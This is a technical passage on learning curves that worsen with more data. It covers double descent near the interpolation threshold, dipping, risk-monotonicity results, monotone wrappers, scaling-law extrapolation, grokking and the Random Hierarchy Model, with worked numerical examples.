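According to *The smallest singular value of a random rectangular matrix* (2008), the smallest singular value is very likely to be at least of the order of √d − √(n−1) when the number of examples, n, is no larger than the number of features, d. With 1,000 features, this difference is about 9 at 500 examples, 1.6 at 900, 0.17 at 990 and 0.016 at 1,000.

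Poggio, Kur and Banburski (2019), in *Double descent in the condition number*, give formulas for large random matrices that put the condition number at

(1 + √(n/d)) / (1 − √(n/d))

for n < d, and the same with n and d swapped for n > d. It is 5.8 at 500 examples, 38 at 900 and about 400 at 990, and it is back to 5.8 at 2,000. The matrix is most sensitive when it is square, which is surprising at first, because only a square matrix has an ordinary inverse.

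The Cauchy interlacing theorem explains why the approach to the threshold is so regular. *On the effect of noise on fitting linear regression models* (2024) uses it to show that, for a fixed number of examples, the condition number cannot fall as the number of features grows towards the number of examples. Swapping rows and columns gives the same result for a growing training set. While n is below d, a new example cannot raise the smallest non-zero singular value or lower the largest, so the condition number cannot fall.

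### A worked example

Nakkiran's example has d = 1,000, σ = 0.1 and ‖β‖ = 1, so the noise variance is 1% of the signal variance. The approximate formulas give the following values.

| Training examples | From missing directions | From fitted noise | Excess error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.90 |
| 500 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.51 |
| 800 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| 900 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
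| 950 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| 990 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 1,100 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2,000 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

At 500 examples, one more example reduces the error from missing directions by 0.001 and increases the error from noise by only 0.00004. At 900, the two effects are equal, so the total error stops falling. At 990, one more example still reduces the first error by 0.001 but increases the error from noise by about 0.1.

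Always predicting zero would give an excess error of 1, which is lower than the trained model's error between about 990 and 1,010 examples. Discarding 90 of 990 examples would cut the error to about a fifth. The error does not fall back below its earlier minimum of 0.19 until about 1,053 examples.

The approximations are good except close to the peak. At 990 examples, the exact formula of Belkin and colleagues gives 1.11 instead of 1.00, and at 998 it gives about 10. Nakkiran simulated the example 50 times at each training set size, and the averages were close to the approximate curve.

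The noise level determines where the error starts to rise. Setting the slope of the formula to zero gives a minimum at n = d(1 − σ/‖β‖), which is 900 here. With σ = 0.5 the minimum would be at 500, and with σ at or above 1 the error would rise from the first example to the threshold. With σ = 0.01, the error would exceed its earlier minimum only between about 990 and 1,005 examples, so an experimenter could easily miss the peak.

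These are averages, and an individual training set may behave differently. Li, Xie and Wang (2020), in *Provable More Data Hurt in High Dimensional Least Squares Estimator*, worked out how the error varies between training sets, without requiring normally distributed inputs. With 100 features, they found pairs of training set sizes below 100 for which the 95% range of errors at the larger size lay entirely above the range at the smaller one, so the rise in error was larger than the usual variation between training sets.

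### What an extrapolation would miss

Suppose an analyst knows the floor, measures the excess error at 500 and 800 examples and draws a power law through the two points. The power law predicts an excess of about 0.17 at 990, where the formula gives 1.0. The measurements don't show that the excess will soon increase, because its local exponent is still rising, from about 0.1 at 100 examples to 0.9 at 500 and 2.5 at 800. The excess falls most steeply shortly before it starts to increase, and by 900 its local exponent is zero.

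Measuring over a wider range helps only if some of the sizes fall near the peak. An analyst who starts at 100 examples and keeps doubling gets excess errors of 0.90, 0.80, 0.61, 0.24, 0.017 and 0.0045. The errors fall at every step, so the curve looks like an early plateau followed by a sudden drop between 800 and 1,600 examples, and the analyst misses the peak at 1,000.

Forecasts from beyond the peak are wrong in a less obvious way, because they predict too small an excess. The local exponent for n > d is n/(n − d), which is 2 at 2,000 examples, 1.33 at 4,000 and 1.07 at 16,000, so a power law fitted early is too steep. A power law through 2,000 and 4,000 examples has an exponent of about 1.6 and predicts an excess of 0.00037 at 16,000, where the formula gives 0.00067. The error is larger when the measurements are closer to the peak, and a power law through 1,100 and 2,000 examples predicts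 an excess at 16,000 that is 200 times too small.

How much this matters depends on what the analyst wants to know. The floor in this example is 0.01, so the forecast of total error at 16,000 examples is only about 3% too low, but at 990 examples it is less than a fifth of the true value.

### The curve without label noise

With σ = 0 the second term disappears, and the error falls linearly to zero at n = d. Krogh and Hertz, in *Dynamics of Generalization in Linear Perceptrons*, an early analysis of the problem from physics, described this as a phase transition from imperfect to perfect generalisation. But when they added noise to the weight updates during training, the error this caused grew without limit as the training set shrank towards d examples.

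Their analysis shows that training time also affects the peak. Gradient descent takes time proportional to 1/(1 − √(n/d))² to converge, so in the worked example it takes about 3,400 times as long at 990 examples as at 500. It is slowest in the directions with the smallest singular values, which also amplify noise the most. A learner that stops early has fitted little of the noise in those directions, so its peak is lower.

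The peak can occur even with noiseless labels if the model lacks some of the relevant features. In the exact formula of Belkin and colleagues, the features are independent, so the omitted ones act just like label noise, and their squared weights add to σ². If the labels in the worked example were noiseless but 1% of the signal came from features outside the model, the peak would be almost the same. Nakkiran notes that the bias can also rise with more data when the true relationship is nonlinear.

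### Early work on peaking

The term "double descent" became popular after a 2019 paper by Belkin, Hsu, Ma and Mandal, which was mainly about error as a function of model size. In *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent*, Loog, Viering and colleagues (2020) replied that researchers had known the effect for three decades. They trace it to 1989 experiments in which Vallet and colleagues plotted error against the number of training examples for classifiers fitted to the class labels by minimum-norm least squares. In another 1989 paper, *Solving the problem of overfitting of the pseudo-inverse solution for classification learning*, Vallet, Cailton and Refregier linked the poor results to the spread of the eigenvalues of the data's covariance matrix, which are essentially squared singular values.

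Opper and colleagues gave the first theory in 1990. They proved that, in certain settings with very many inputs, the error peaks at n/d = 1 and falls as soon as n/d moves away from 1 in either direction. Duin later found similar peaks on real data by varying the number of features.

Raudys and Duin explained the peak for a limited number of examples in 1998. *A Survey of Learning Curves with Bad Behavior* (Loog and Viering, 2022) summarises their analysis, which splits a classifier's error into three parts. More data improves the estimated class averages and reduces the loss from working in too few dimensions. But while n is below d, each example also adds another eigenvalue of the covariance matrix for the classifier to estimate. Many of these eigenvalues are small, and the classifier divides by them, so small errors in estimating them have large effects. The same mechanism operates in linear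 regression.

As a remedy, Skurichina and Duin tried adding random features that carry no information. *Regularisation of Linear Classifiers by Adding Redundant Features* describes this as a way of injecting noise. The regression formula shows why it can help. With 1,000 examples and 1,000 features, the expected error is infinite. Adding 1,000 useless features raises d to 2,000, which moves the learner far from the threshold and reduces the excess to 0.51. Adding 1,000 examples instead would work much better, reducing the excess to 0.01.

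Not every linear classifier has a peak in its error. According to Loog and colleagues, Duin's experiments with support vector machines, which look for the widest gap between two classes, showed steadily falling error, and physicists derived the same result for a closely related method. Whether the error peaks near n = d therefore depends on what the learner minimises as well as on the number of parameters.

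### Optimal ridge regularization

Ridge regression adds a penalty to least squares. It minimises

(total squared error on the training set) + λ·(squared length of the weights)

so a larger λ pulls the weights harder towards zero. Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, proved that, in the set-up above, ridge regression with the best λ is a monotone learner. The result holds for every β, every noise level and every number of features, and it needs no large-d approximation. The best λ is dσ²/‖β‖², which is 10 in the worked example and, conveniently, the same for every training set size.

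With this λ, the expected excess error is the average over training sets of

Σ σ²/(s_i² + λ)

where the sum runs over all d directions and s_i is the singular value in direction i, or zero if the data do not cover that direction. An additional example cannot lower any s_i, so no term can grow.

Without the penalty, least squares ignores a direction that the data do not cover, which adds ‖β‖²/d to the error on average. Once an example covers that direction weakly, least squares estimates the weight there, and noise adds an error of σ²/s_i², which can be enormous. With the best λ, each direction adds at most σ²/λ = ‖β‖²/d, so a weakly covered direction never adds more error than an uncovered one.

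With ridge, the excess error in the worked example for large d is 0.51 at 500 examples, 0.23 at 800, 0.15 at 900, 0.10 at 990 and 0.06 at 1,100. Ridge barely changes the error far from the threshold but cuts it tenfold at 990. The curve is still not a power law. A line through 500 and 800 examples now predicts 0.16 at 990, which is too high, whereas without ridge the prediction was far too low. A line through 2,000 and 4,000 still predicts too low an error at 16,000.

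The theorem requires isotropic Gaussian inputs, a linear relationship and noise with constant variance. The curve is also monotone when λ is above the best value, but the theorem does not cover values below the best one, and the peak returns when λ is close to zero. In practice nobody knows σ or ‖β‖, so analysts have to tune λ on held-out data.

Nakkiran and colleagues also constructed a counterexample with non-Gaussian inputs and input-dependent noise, in which error rises with more data even at the best λ. For Gaussian inputs that vary more in some directions than others, they conjectured that the best λ still gives a monotone curve, and they checked a sufficient condition numerically in many cases without proving it. They proved monotonicity for such inputs with a different penalty, based on the inputs' covariance, which one can estimate from unlabelled data. Real datasets meet none of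 these conditions exactly, so the rising ridge curve that Ding found for California house prices does not contradict the theorem. Even so, tuned penalties also removed the peak in Nakkiran and colleagues' experiments with random-feature classifiers and convolutional networks.

### More than one peak

In linear regression the number of parameters equals the number of input features, but a neural network usually has many more parameters than inputs. d'Ascoli, Sagun and Biroli (2020), in *Triple descent and the Two Kinds of Overfitting*, found that either number can set the position of a peak, and that one learning curve can have two peaks.

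A random-feature model is a two-layer network whose first layer has fixed random weights, so only the second layer learns. The first layer and a nonlinear function turn D input variables into P random features, and ridge regression then fits the labels. Test error can peak when the number of training examples, n, equals D, and again when n equals P. If P = 10D, an analyst who has just passed the first peak may have only a tenth of the examples needed to reach the second.

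The peak at n = D comes only from label noise. The peak at n = P also comes from the random choice of first-layer weights, so it remains even when the labels have no noise. A suitable penalty, or averaging several networks with different random weights, suppresses the peak at n = P but has little effect on the one at n = D.

This difference arises because the nonlinear function already acts like a penalty. In high dimensions, it behaves like a linear function plus independent noise in the features. At n = D, that noise raises the small singular values of the linear part, much as λ does in ridge regression. A more nonlinear function produces a smaller peak at n = D and a larger one at n = P.

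Both peaks appear only when there is a lot of noise. d'Ascoli and colleagues found only the peak at n = P when the signal's variance was twice the noise's, and both peaks when it was a fifth of the noise's. Small trained networks with 196 inputs showed the same pattern in a noisy regression task. The name "triple descent" is slightly misleading, because in most cases the error does not fall before the first peak. On image data, whose features are correlated and have different variances, several smaller peaks can appear below n = D.

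### A compression account of the peak

A newer explanation puts the blame on choosing a single model. Cheng and Spiegel (2026), in *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, use the link between prediction and data compression: a model that gives the data higher probability can store them in a shorter code. They prove that the excess loss of the best-fitting model is at most the sum of four terms:

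- the effect of any mismatch between the true source and the closest model in the class
- the unavoidable cost of not knowing which model in the class is right
- the cost of starting from a poor prior, meaning the weights given to the models before seeing any data
- the extra loss from using the single best-fitting model instead of a Bayesian average, which weights every model by its plausibility given the data

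To isolate the fourth term, they trained convolutional networks of different widths on 50,000 images with completely random labels from ten classes. The first term is then zero, because a network can give every class the same probability, which is the right answer. Near the interpolation threshold, single networks had an average loss of 8.66, while an approximate Bayesian average had 2.30, the loss of uniform guessing. The single networks had memorised random labels and made confident predictions from them.

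This supports the fourth term as a major cause of the peak, but the bound is only an upper limit, and Cheng and Spiegel varied the width of the network while keeping the amount of data fixed. Linear regression allows the same comparison while varying the amount of data instead. If each weight has a normal prior with variance ‖β‖²/d, the Bayesian average is exactly ridge regression with the best λ. In the worked example, the single minimum-norm fit and the average both have an excess error of about 0.51 at 500 examples. At 990 examples, their errors are 1.00 and 0.10, and by 2,000 both are about 0.01.

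## Theory: other ways in which more data makes a learner worse

In regression, the error peaks near the interpolation threshold and falls again with more data. More data can also hurt a model with a single parameter, even thousands of examples past that threshold, and sometimes the error never comes back down. Most of the known cases are small artificial problems, simple enough that we can derive exactly why the error rises.

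### Dipping

Most classifiers minimise a surrogate loss, such as the squared difference between a prediction and a numerical class label, because the error rate itself is hard to optimise. If the model is flexible enough, minimising many of the usual surrogates also gives the lowest error rate. A more restricted model may be unable to achieve both a low surrogate loss and a low error rate, in which case training reduces the surrogate loss even if the error rate rises.

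In 2012, Loog and Duin described a pattern they called dipping, in which the error rate improves at first, then worsens with more data and never recovers. According to Loog and Viering, dipping requires a misspecified model, meaning one that cannot represent the data source perfectly, and a learner that optimises something other than the measure used to evaluate it. Loog and Duin built a one-dimensional problem on which many well-known linear classifiers dip.

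A simpler case with invented numbers has the same cause. The nearest-mean classifier puts a centre for each class where the average squared distance to that class's training examples is smallest, which is at their mean. It then gives each new input the class of the nearer centre. In one dimension this amounts to a cut-off halfway between the two centres. Suppose the data consist of

- class A at position 0 (50% of inputs)
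- class B at position 1 (49.5%)
- stray members of class B at position −999 (0.5%).

The best cut-off is 0.5, with B on the right, and it misclassifies only the strays. The learner finds this cut-off if its training set contains both classes and no strays. But one stray pulls the mean of B below zero unless there are at least 1,000 examples of B to outweigh it. The cut-off then moves below zero, with B on the left, and the learner misclassifies every ordinary member of B. With unlimited data, strays make up 1% of class B, so its mean is about −9.

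| Training examples | Expected error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 25.5% |
| 5 | 4.7% |
| 8 | 2.8% |
| 10 | 3.0% |
| 100 | 19.8% |
| 500 | 45.5% |
| unlimited | 49.5% |

(A learner that has seen only one class always predicts that class.)

Small training sets do well because they usually miss the strays. With more examples, the learner still gets better at its own task, since its estimate of the mean is closer to the true mean on average. Someone who measured this curve only up to eight examples would see a fast decline and have no reason to expect the rise.

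Loog and Viering cite a construction by Ben-David and colleagues in which every linear classifier trained on a convex (bowl-shaped) surrogate loss ends up with an error rate arbitrarily close to 100%. They also count some less obvious cases as dipping. The decision-tree method C4.5 got worse with more data when the label depended on whether an even or odd number of features were on, probably because it builds the tree greedily, one split at a time. In transfer learning, extra data from a related task can hurt performance on the target task because the learner is fitting both.

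### Learners judged on the loss they minimise

More data can also hurt a learner that minimises the loss it is judged on, rather than a surrogate. Such a learner picks the model with the lowest average loss on the training set, which is called empirical risk minimisation. One standard textbook, however, states that its learning curve must start to fall once the training set is larger than the VC dimension.

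Loog, Viering and Mey (2019), in *Minimizers of the Empirical Risk and Risk Monotonicity*, proved that for several standard learners, and for every n, there is a data source on which the expected loss is higher with n + 1 examples than with n. Their proof covers linear models without an intercept (a constant term) under squared loss, absolute loss and the hinge loss used in support vector machines. They proved a similar result for estimating the variance of a normal distribution whose mean is known.

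One of their examples has a single weight w, and the model predicts w·x for the input x. Nearly all examples have input 0.1 and label 1. One in 100,000 has input 1 and label 1. The common examples alone give w = 10, which fits them perfectly. If the training set of n examples contains one rare example, it pulls the weight down, and the squared error on the common input becomes

0.81 / (1 + 0.01(n − 1))²

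The probability that the training set contains a rare example is about n/100,000, so the expected damage is proportional to n times the expression above. While n is small, the denominator barely changes and the damage grows in proportion to n, but when n is large, the denominator grows faster than n and the damage shrinks. The expected loss peaks at 0.00101 with 99 examples, compared with 0.00082 for a single example and 0.00081 for unlimited data.

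Double descent can't explain this peak, because a model with one weight reaches its interpolation threshold at about one example. Dipping can't explain it either, because the model is trained and tested on the same loss, and the loss eventually recovers. The peak can also come arbitrarily late. If the common input is 0.01 instead of 0.1, the peak moves to 9,999 examples, provided the rare example is rare enough.

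Here the source has to change with n, and each source produces only one rise. With absolute loss, a single source can make the loss rise repeatedly. Suppose the rare example now makes up 10% of the data. The best weight for a training set is 1 if at least one in eleven of its examples is rare, and 10 otherwise. The expected loss is 0.81 for a weight of 1 and 0.90 for a weight of 10. With 11 training examples, one rare example is enough to give the better weight, but with 12 the learner needs two. The expected loss therefore jumps from 0.838 to 0.869 when the twelfth example is added. It then falls to 0.841 at 22 examples and jumps to 0.863 at 23. The loss jumps again after every multiple of eleven, although the jumps eventually become negligible.

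Penalizing the weight or adding an intercept doesn't always stop the loss from rising with more data. In another version of the squared-loss problem, the plain learner's curve was monotone but became non-monotone when Loog and colleagues added a small penalty on the weight. They also found a problem with three possible data points on which the loss rises even though the model has an intercept.

Some learners are provably monotone. If we estimate the mean of a normal distribution with known spread, the expected excess loss is exactly proportional to 1/n. A learner that memorises its training examples and gives every other input a default label is also monotone, although it has infinite VC dimension and no PAC guarantee.

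### Bayesian learners and lucky priors

A Bayesian learner updates its prior as data arrive. If the problems it faces are drawn from that prior, its error averaged over those problems never rises as the data grow. Its error on an individual problem may still rise, even when the model is correct.

Loog and Viering illustrate this with an example from Grünwald and Kotłowski. A learner estimates the probability that a coin lands heads, starting with a uniform prior that treats every bias as equally likely. After h heads in n flips, it estimates the probability of heads as (h + 1)/(n + 2). The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the result of the next flip.

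Suppose the coin is fair. Before any flips the learner predicts 1/2, which is right, so it starts at the lowest possible loss, 0.693. After one flip it predicts 2/3 for whichever side came up, and the loss rises to 0.752.

| Flips seen | Expected loss, fair coin | Average over all biases |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 0.752 | 0.637 |
| 2 | 0.765 | 0.606 |
| 3 | 0.764 | 0.587 |
| 4 | 0.759 | 0.573 |
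| 100 | 0.698 | 0.505 |
| unlimited | 0.693 | 0.500 |

The loss for the fair coin peaks after two flips and then slowly returns to where it started. The learner's updates are still correct, because most coins in the prior are biased, and for those it makes sense to move the estimate away from 1/2. Any prior or penalty that happens to favour the right answer can produce a similar temporary rise in loss, because the first few noisy examples can only pull the learner away from that answer.

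A wrong, or misspecified, model causes more serious trouble. Grünwald and van Ommen studied Bayesian linear regression on data that break the assumption of constant noise. A fair coin toss decided whether each example came from a noisy linear relationship that the model could represent or was a fixed point with no noise. According to Loog and Viering, the squared error had a broad peak in various experiments, and neither double descent, dipping nor the known sensitivity of squared loss to outliers explains it. Because the calculations involved no approximations, Grünwald and van Ommen concluded that Bayes' rule itself failed under the misspecification. Their remedy raises the likelihood, the probability that a model gives the data, to some power before updating, which changes the weight of the data relative to the prior. The right power depends on the problem, and the learner can't find it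 by Bayesian updating.

Gaussian process regression can also get worse with more data when its assumptions about smoothness or noise are wrong. Sollich found learning curves with several peaks and plateaus, even after averaging over problems. In one test case, with inputs at the corners of a high-dimensional cube, the curve became monotone when the learner adjusted its length scale and noise level to the data.

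### Keeping the old model

If a model trained on 1,100 examples is worse than one trained on 1,000, an engineer can keep the earlier model. *Making Learners (More) Monotone* (Viering, Mey and Loog, 2019) automates this choice with a wrapper, a procedure that can be applied to any existing classifier. In each round, the wrapper trains a new model on all the data so far and compares it with the current one on fresh examples. It switches only if the new model is significantly better in a statistical test. The fresh examples then join the training data.

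If the test wrongly approves a model at most 5% of the time, the probability that a run of n rounds never gets worse is at least 0.95^n, which is 36% for 20 rounds and less than 0.1% for 150. In practice, fewer than 1% of the decisions on handwritten digits made the error worse. A stricter test improves the guarantee, but the wrapper can then get stuck with the old model. Even at the 5% level, the new model has to correct at least five of the old one's mistakes in a batch to replace it. An old model that is wrong 5% of the time makes only two mistakes on average in a batch of 40, so the wrapper will usually keep it however good the new one is.

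Viering and colleagues compared the wrapper with a standard least-squares classifier and with one whose penalty they tuned on held-out data. The table gives the error rate averaged over all rounds.

| Method | Peaking problem | Dipping problem | Handwritten digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.8% | 49% | 42% |
| Wrapper with test | 20.8% | 38% | 41% |
| Tuned penalty | 14.7% | 49% | 35% |

The wrapper learned slightly more slowly on the peaking problem but did much better on the dipping problem. The tuned penalty worked best on the peaking problem and the digits, where it also removed every rise from the average curve, but it did not help with dipping. A penalty that removes double descent therefore does not protect against a mismatch between the surrogate and the error rate.

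Viering and Loog asked whether making a learner monotone always slows its learning. Mhammedi (2020), in *Risk-Monotonicity in Statistical Learning*, showed that the slowdown can be small in theory. His wrapper works for any bounded loss and needs no separate validation data. It switches to a new model only when that model's average loss is lower than the current model's by more than a margin that allows for chance. With high probability its loss never rises once n passes a modest minimum, and its excess loss is at most three times that of the original learner plus a term that is often smaller. But it may have to train the original learner n times, and Mhammedi did not test it in practice.

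### Exact guarantees and their price

Both wrappers leave a small probability of switching to a worse model, so they don't guarantee that C(n), the average over training sets, never rises. Mhammedi first claimed such a guarantee, but Bousquet and his collaborators found a mistake in the proof. The corrected theorem allows a small rise at each step.

The question goes back to a 1996 textbook by Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi, who called a classification rule "smart" if its expected error never rises as training examples are added, whatever the data source. They showed that the nearest-neighbour rule isn't smart. For example, suppose 10% of inputs are exactly 0 and belong to class B, while the rest are spread evenly between −1 and 1 and belong to class A. The expected error is 18.0% with one training example and 19.1% with two. The second example makes it more likely that the training set contains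 a 0, and the rule then assigns class B to every input closer to 0 than to the other example.

A rule is universally consistent if its error approaches the lowest possible value for every source. Devroye and colleagues conjectured that no smart rule is universally consistent. Pestov (2021) disproved this by constructing one for two classes. It divides the inputs into intervals, predicts the majority label in each, and splits an interval only if its labels are sufficiently mixed.

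Bousquet, Daniely and colleagues (2022), in *Monotone Learning*, then proved that any classifier can be made monotone in expected error rate, for any finite number of classes. They note that Pestov's rule converges more slowly, because it needs very large increases in data from one stage to the next. Their own idea is to make the model slightly worse on purpose, and to reduce the handicap as data accumulate. With two classes it works like this:

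1. Divide the training set into blocks, each four times as large as the one before, and ignore leftover examples. One more block, the same size as the largest, is kept for step 3.
2. After each block, decide whether a model trained on the earlier blocks should replace the current one, using the new block as a test.
3. On the final block, compare the chosen model with its exact opposite, which swaps the two labels, and keep the better one.
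4. With probability 1/(2√N), where N is the size of the final block, ignore step 3 and pick one of the two at random.

When N grows from 100 to 400, the probability of a random pick falls from 5% to 2.5%. The probability of switching to a worse model is at most 2.5%, so the gain from less randomness is at least as large as the expected loss from a bad switch. Step 3 is necessary because random picks must make the model worse, and they would improve a model that is wrong more than half the time.

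Making the learner monotone can greatly increase its error. With m examples, its error is only guaranteed to be no more than that of the original learner trained on some number of examples between about m/30 and m, plus an extra term of order √(log m / m). If the original learner's excess error follows a power law with exponent 0.5, training on one thirtieth of the data makes that excess about 5.5 times as large. The random pick alone adds an error of at least 1/(4√N), so even when the original learner's error falls exponentially, the monotone learner's error falls no faster than a power law with exponent 0.5.

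Bousquet and colleagues left open whether a monotone learner can match the best possible rates, including exponential ones, and whether every learnable class has a monotone learner that minimises training error. Their theorem applies only to the error rate, and Mhammedi's weaker theorem only to bounded losses. Neither covers the usual loss for language models, which has no upper bound because a model can give the correct next word a probability arbitrarily close to zero.

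## Experiments: deep networks trained on very little data

The standard picture of a deep network's learning curve has three regions. With very little data the network does no better than guessing, then its error falls as a power law, and finally it levels off at the irreducible error. This picture comes from experiments that Hestness and colleagues published in 2017, which used about 50 years of GPU time. They measured the power-law region thoroughly, but observed the guessing region in only one domain and never reached the irreducible error on a real task.

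### Where the three-region picture comes from

Hestness and colleagues started with leading models for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. In each domain they shuffled the training data and took subsets spanning two to three orders of magnitude in size, each about twice as large as the one before. For the smallest subset they searched for the model size with the lowest error on held-out data. For each later subset they tried a range of larger models, and in most cases also different batch sizes and learning rates.

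| Domain | Error measure | Exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | wrong word pieces | 0.128 |
| Language, by word | cross-entropy | 0.066 to 0.070 |
| Language, by character | cross-entropy | 0.094 |
| Images | wrong label | 0.309 |
| Images | cross-entropy | 0.350 |
| Speech | wrong characters | 0.296 to 0.299 |

(Cross-entropy is the loss that penalises a low probability for the right answer.)

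Changing the architecture or the optimiser moved a curve up or down but hardly altered its slope. Changing the error measure had a larger effect on the slope. The exponent was 0.488, well outside the usual range of 0.07 to 0.35, when an image counted as wrong only if the right label was missing from the network's top five guesses.

The guessing region appeared on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The training subsets ranged from 1 to 800 images per class. Below about 25 images per class, the networks were wrong about 99.9% of the time, as they would be if they guessed at random. The paper describes its figure of all three regions as a "cartoon sketch".

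Bad tuning or bad initialisation can keep a network at the guessing level, just as too little data can. Hestness and colleagues ran into such "accuracy cliffs" on training sets large enough for the error to follow a power law.

Viering and Loog object that Hestness and colleagues compared the power law with no other formula, did not analyse how well it fitted, and needed heavy tuning at every size to produce a straight line. They consider the power law no more than "a good candidate". The tuning could also have made the curves look straighter than they are. When the language models began to drift off the line, at 10% of the dataset for words and 2% for characters, Hestness and colleagues took this as a sign of poor settings and searched harder, which usually closed much of the gap. This was sensible engineering, but they had no such reason to keep searching when a point already lay on the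 line.

*Beyond Human-Level Accuracy* (Hestness, Ardalani and Diamos, 2019) extrapolated the power-law region of learning curves to error targets that experts considered desirable. By this estimate, speech recognition would need 33 times as much data as the best systems then used, and character-level language models 971 times as much. Such estimates are very sensitive to the exponent when it is small. If the character-level exponent were 10% below 0.094, the requirement would rise from 971 to about 2,100 times. The formula also had no floor on the loss, although the language targets were close to estimates of the lowest loss that English text allows. A floor near the target could make the data requirement far larger.

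### Fixed models and the best model at each size

Most of these exponents describe a composite curve, which shows the error of the best model size at each training set size. The error of a model of fixed size levels off sooner. In speech recognition, a network with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving at around 170 hours of audio, and one with 6 million at around 860 hours.

In translation, the fixed models had larger exponents than the composite curve, although the composite curve is at least as good at every training set size. This is possible because a fixed model's exponent describes how fast its error above its own floor shrinks, while the composite exponent describes how fast the total error shrinks.

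The composite curve runs along the underside of all the fixed-size curves. If model size can vary continuously, it touches each of them, with equal slope, at the training set size where that model is the best choice. The smaller translation model had an exponent of 0.360, so the slope of its total error matches the composite curve's 0.128 when the excess makes up 36% of the error. From that point, 100 times as much data would cut this model's error by about 29%, while the composite curve would fall by about 45% because the model could grow with the data. A forecaster who measures a single small model and plans to train a larger one later will therefore be too pessimistic.

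### A formula that includes the guessing level

A power law with a floor goes to infinity as n approaches zero, while real error stops at the guessing level. Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, joined the two regions in one formula. With m for the number of parameters, they first define

g = n^(−α) + b·m^(−β) + c

and then set

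error = ε₀·g / √(g² + η²)

where ε₀ is the guessing level and η sets the place of the transition. (The paper writes the second line with complex numbers, but it is the same function.) When g is much larger than η, the error is close to ε₀. When g is much smaller, the error is proportional to g, which is a power law in data and in model size plus a floor.

They fitted the formula to six image datasets and three text datasets, using 42 to 49 combinations of model and data size for each dataset and keeping all other settings fixed. For ImageNet, they then fitted it only to models with at most 1/16 of the parameters, trained on at most 1/8 of the images. The forecasts for larger combinations deviated from the measured error by 4.5% on average, with a standard deviation of 4.7%. For WikiText-103, a set of Wikipedia articles, the average deviation was 0.5%.

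The formula also shows how misleading early points can be. If the model is large and the floor negligible, its local exponent is

α·(1 − (error/ε₀)²)

| Error as a share of the guessing level | Local exponent as a share of α |
|---|---|
| 95% | 10% |
| 90% | 19% |
| 70% | 51% |
| 50% | 75% |
| 30% | 91% |

Suppose α is 0.35 and an analyst measures errors at 95% and then 90% of the guessing level, a drop that takes three times as much data. A power law fitted to these two points has an exponent of about 0.05. It predicts that another thousandfold increase in data will bring the error down to 64% of the guessing level, whereas the formula gives 18%.

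Fitting the full formula to those two points would not help much, because they contain almost no information about α. Rosenfeld and colleagues found that extrapolation could fail when the measurements lay near the guessing level. They chose the shape of the transition for convenience, so the shares in the table would differ under another formula. They also required that the error never rise with more data, which rules out peaks and dips.

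### Thresholds in modular arithmetic

On some artificial tasks, a network's test accuracy rises from chance to nearly perfect over a narrow range of training set sizes. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers to fill the gaps in tables of operations such as addition modulo 97. The addition table has 9,409 entries. Every number is replaced by a meaningless symbol, and the network trains on a random share of the entries and is tested on the rest.

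"Grokking" is a long delay between memorising and generalising. In one run, a network trained on half of a modular division table fitted those examples within 1,000 steps but took close to a million to get the other half right.

The delay occurs in training time, but it affects the learning curve because it grows as the training set shrinks. For a network trained on 25–30% of the entries in a table of permutations, removing 1% of the data increased the median time to reach 99% accuracy by 40–50%. With a fixed budget of steps, the network therefore appears to need a minimum amount of data, and a larger budget lowers that minimum. With weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights during training, the network needed less than half as much data as with most other changes to the training method. For one operation, x³ + xy² + y, the networks never generalised within the budget, even when trained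 on 95% of the table.

However long training continues, a threshold in dataset size remains. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) start from the observation that a network can fit the training set either by memorising it or by learning the rule. Weight decay favours the solution that needs smaller weights to give equally confident answers. Memorising more examples requires larger weights, while the weights needed for the rule stay the same size. At a critical dataset size the two solutions need equally large weights, and below that size weight decay favours memorising.

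They tested whether memorising more examples requires larger weights by training networks on random labels, which follow no rule. As the training set grew, these networks needed larger weights to reach the same confidence, while networks that had learned the rule did not.

To find the threshold without waiting for slow runs, they trained a network on the full table until it had learned the rule, then continued training on only part of the table. When that part was below a certain size, test accuracy fell to near zero. The threshold was the same for every strength of weight decay they tried. This is compatible with the large effect of weight decay that Power and colleagues saw, because they compared training with and without it after a fixed number of steps.

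However, the threshold varies between runs. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks from scratch on addition modulo 113, using 1,500 to 2,050 examples, or 12–16% of the addition table. At least six ended at middling accuracy, and many others stayed there for millions of passes through the data before they generalised. C(n) averages over such runs, which turns a sharp threshold into a more gradual fall.

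The amount of data needed varies with the model too. In *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (2024), wider networks needed less data to learn modular addition. *Omnigrok* (2022) reports that the time to generalise also rises rapidly near a critical training set size on images of handwritten digits, in experiments that used unusually large initial weights to cause grokking.

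Varma and colleagues concede that their explanation is incomplete, since grokking also happens without weight decay. They also don't expect such sharp thresholds in realistic tasks. Modular addition has one efficient general rule and one inefficient way to memorise, with nothing in between. Language requires spelling, grammar, arithmetic and many other skills, which a network probably learns at many different training set sizes.

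### The Random Hierarchy Model

For one family of artificial tasks, a formula predicts the threshold. The layered data described earlier, in which each symbol expands into a group of lower-level symbols, come from the Random Hierarchy Model of Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023), in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*. With n_c classes, L levels and m interchangeable groups for each symbol, a deep network needs about

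n_c·m^L

examples. This is the earlier threshold v·m^L when there are as many classes as symbols per level.

They trained convolutional networks on many versions of the task and recorded the smallest training set that brought the error below a tenth of the error from random guessing. The results followed the formula closely. For 8 classes, m = 8, three levels and groups of two symbols, the formula gives 4,096 examples, out of about 16.8 million possible inputs.

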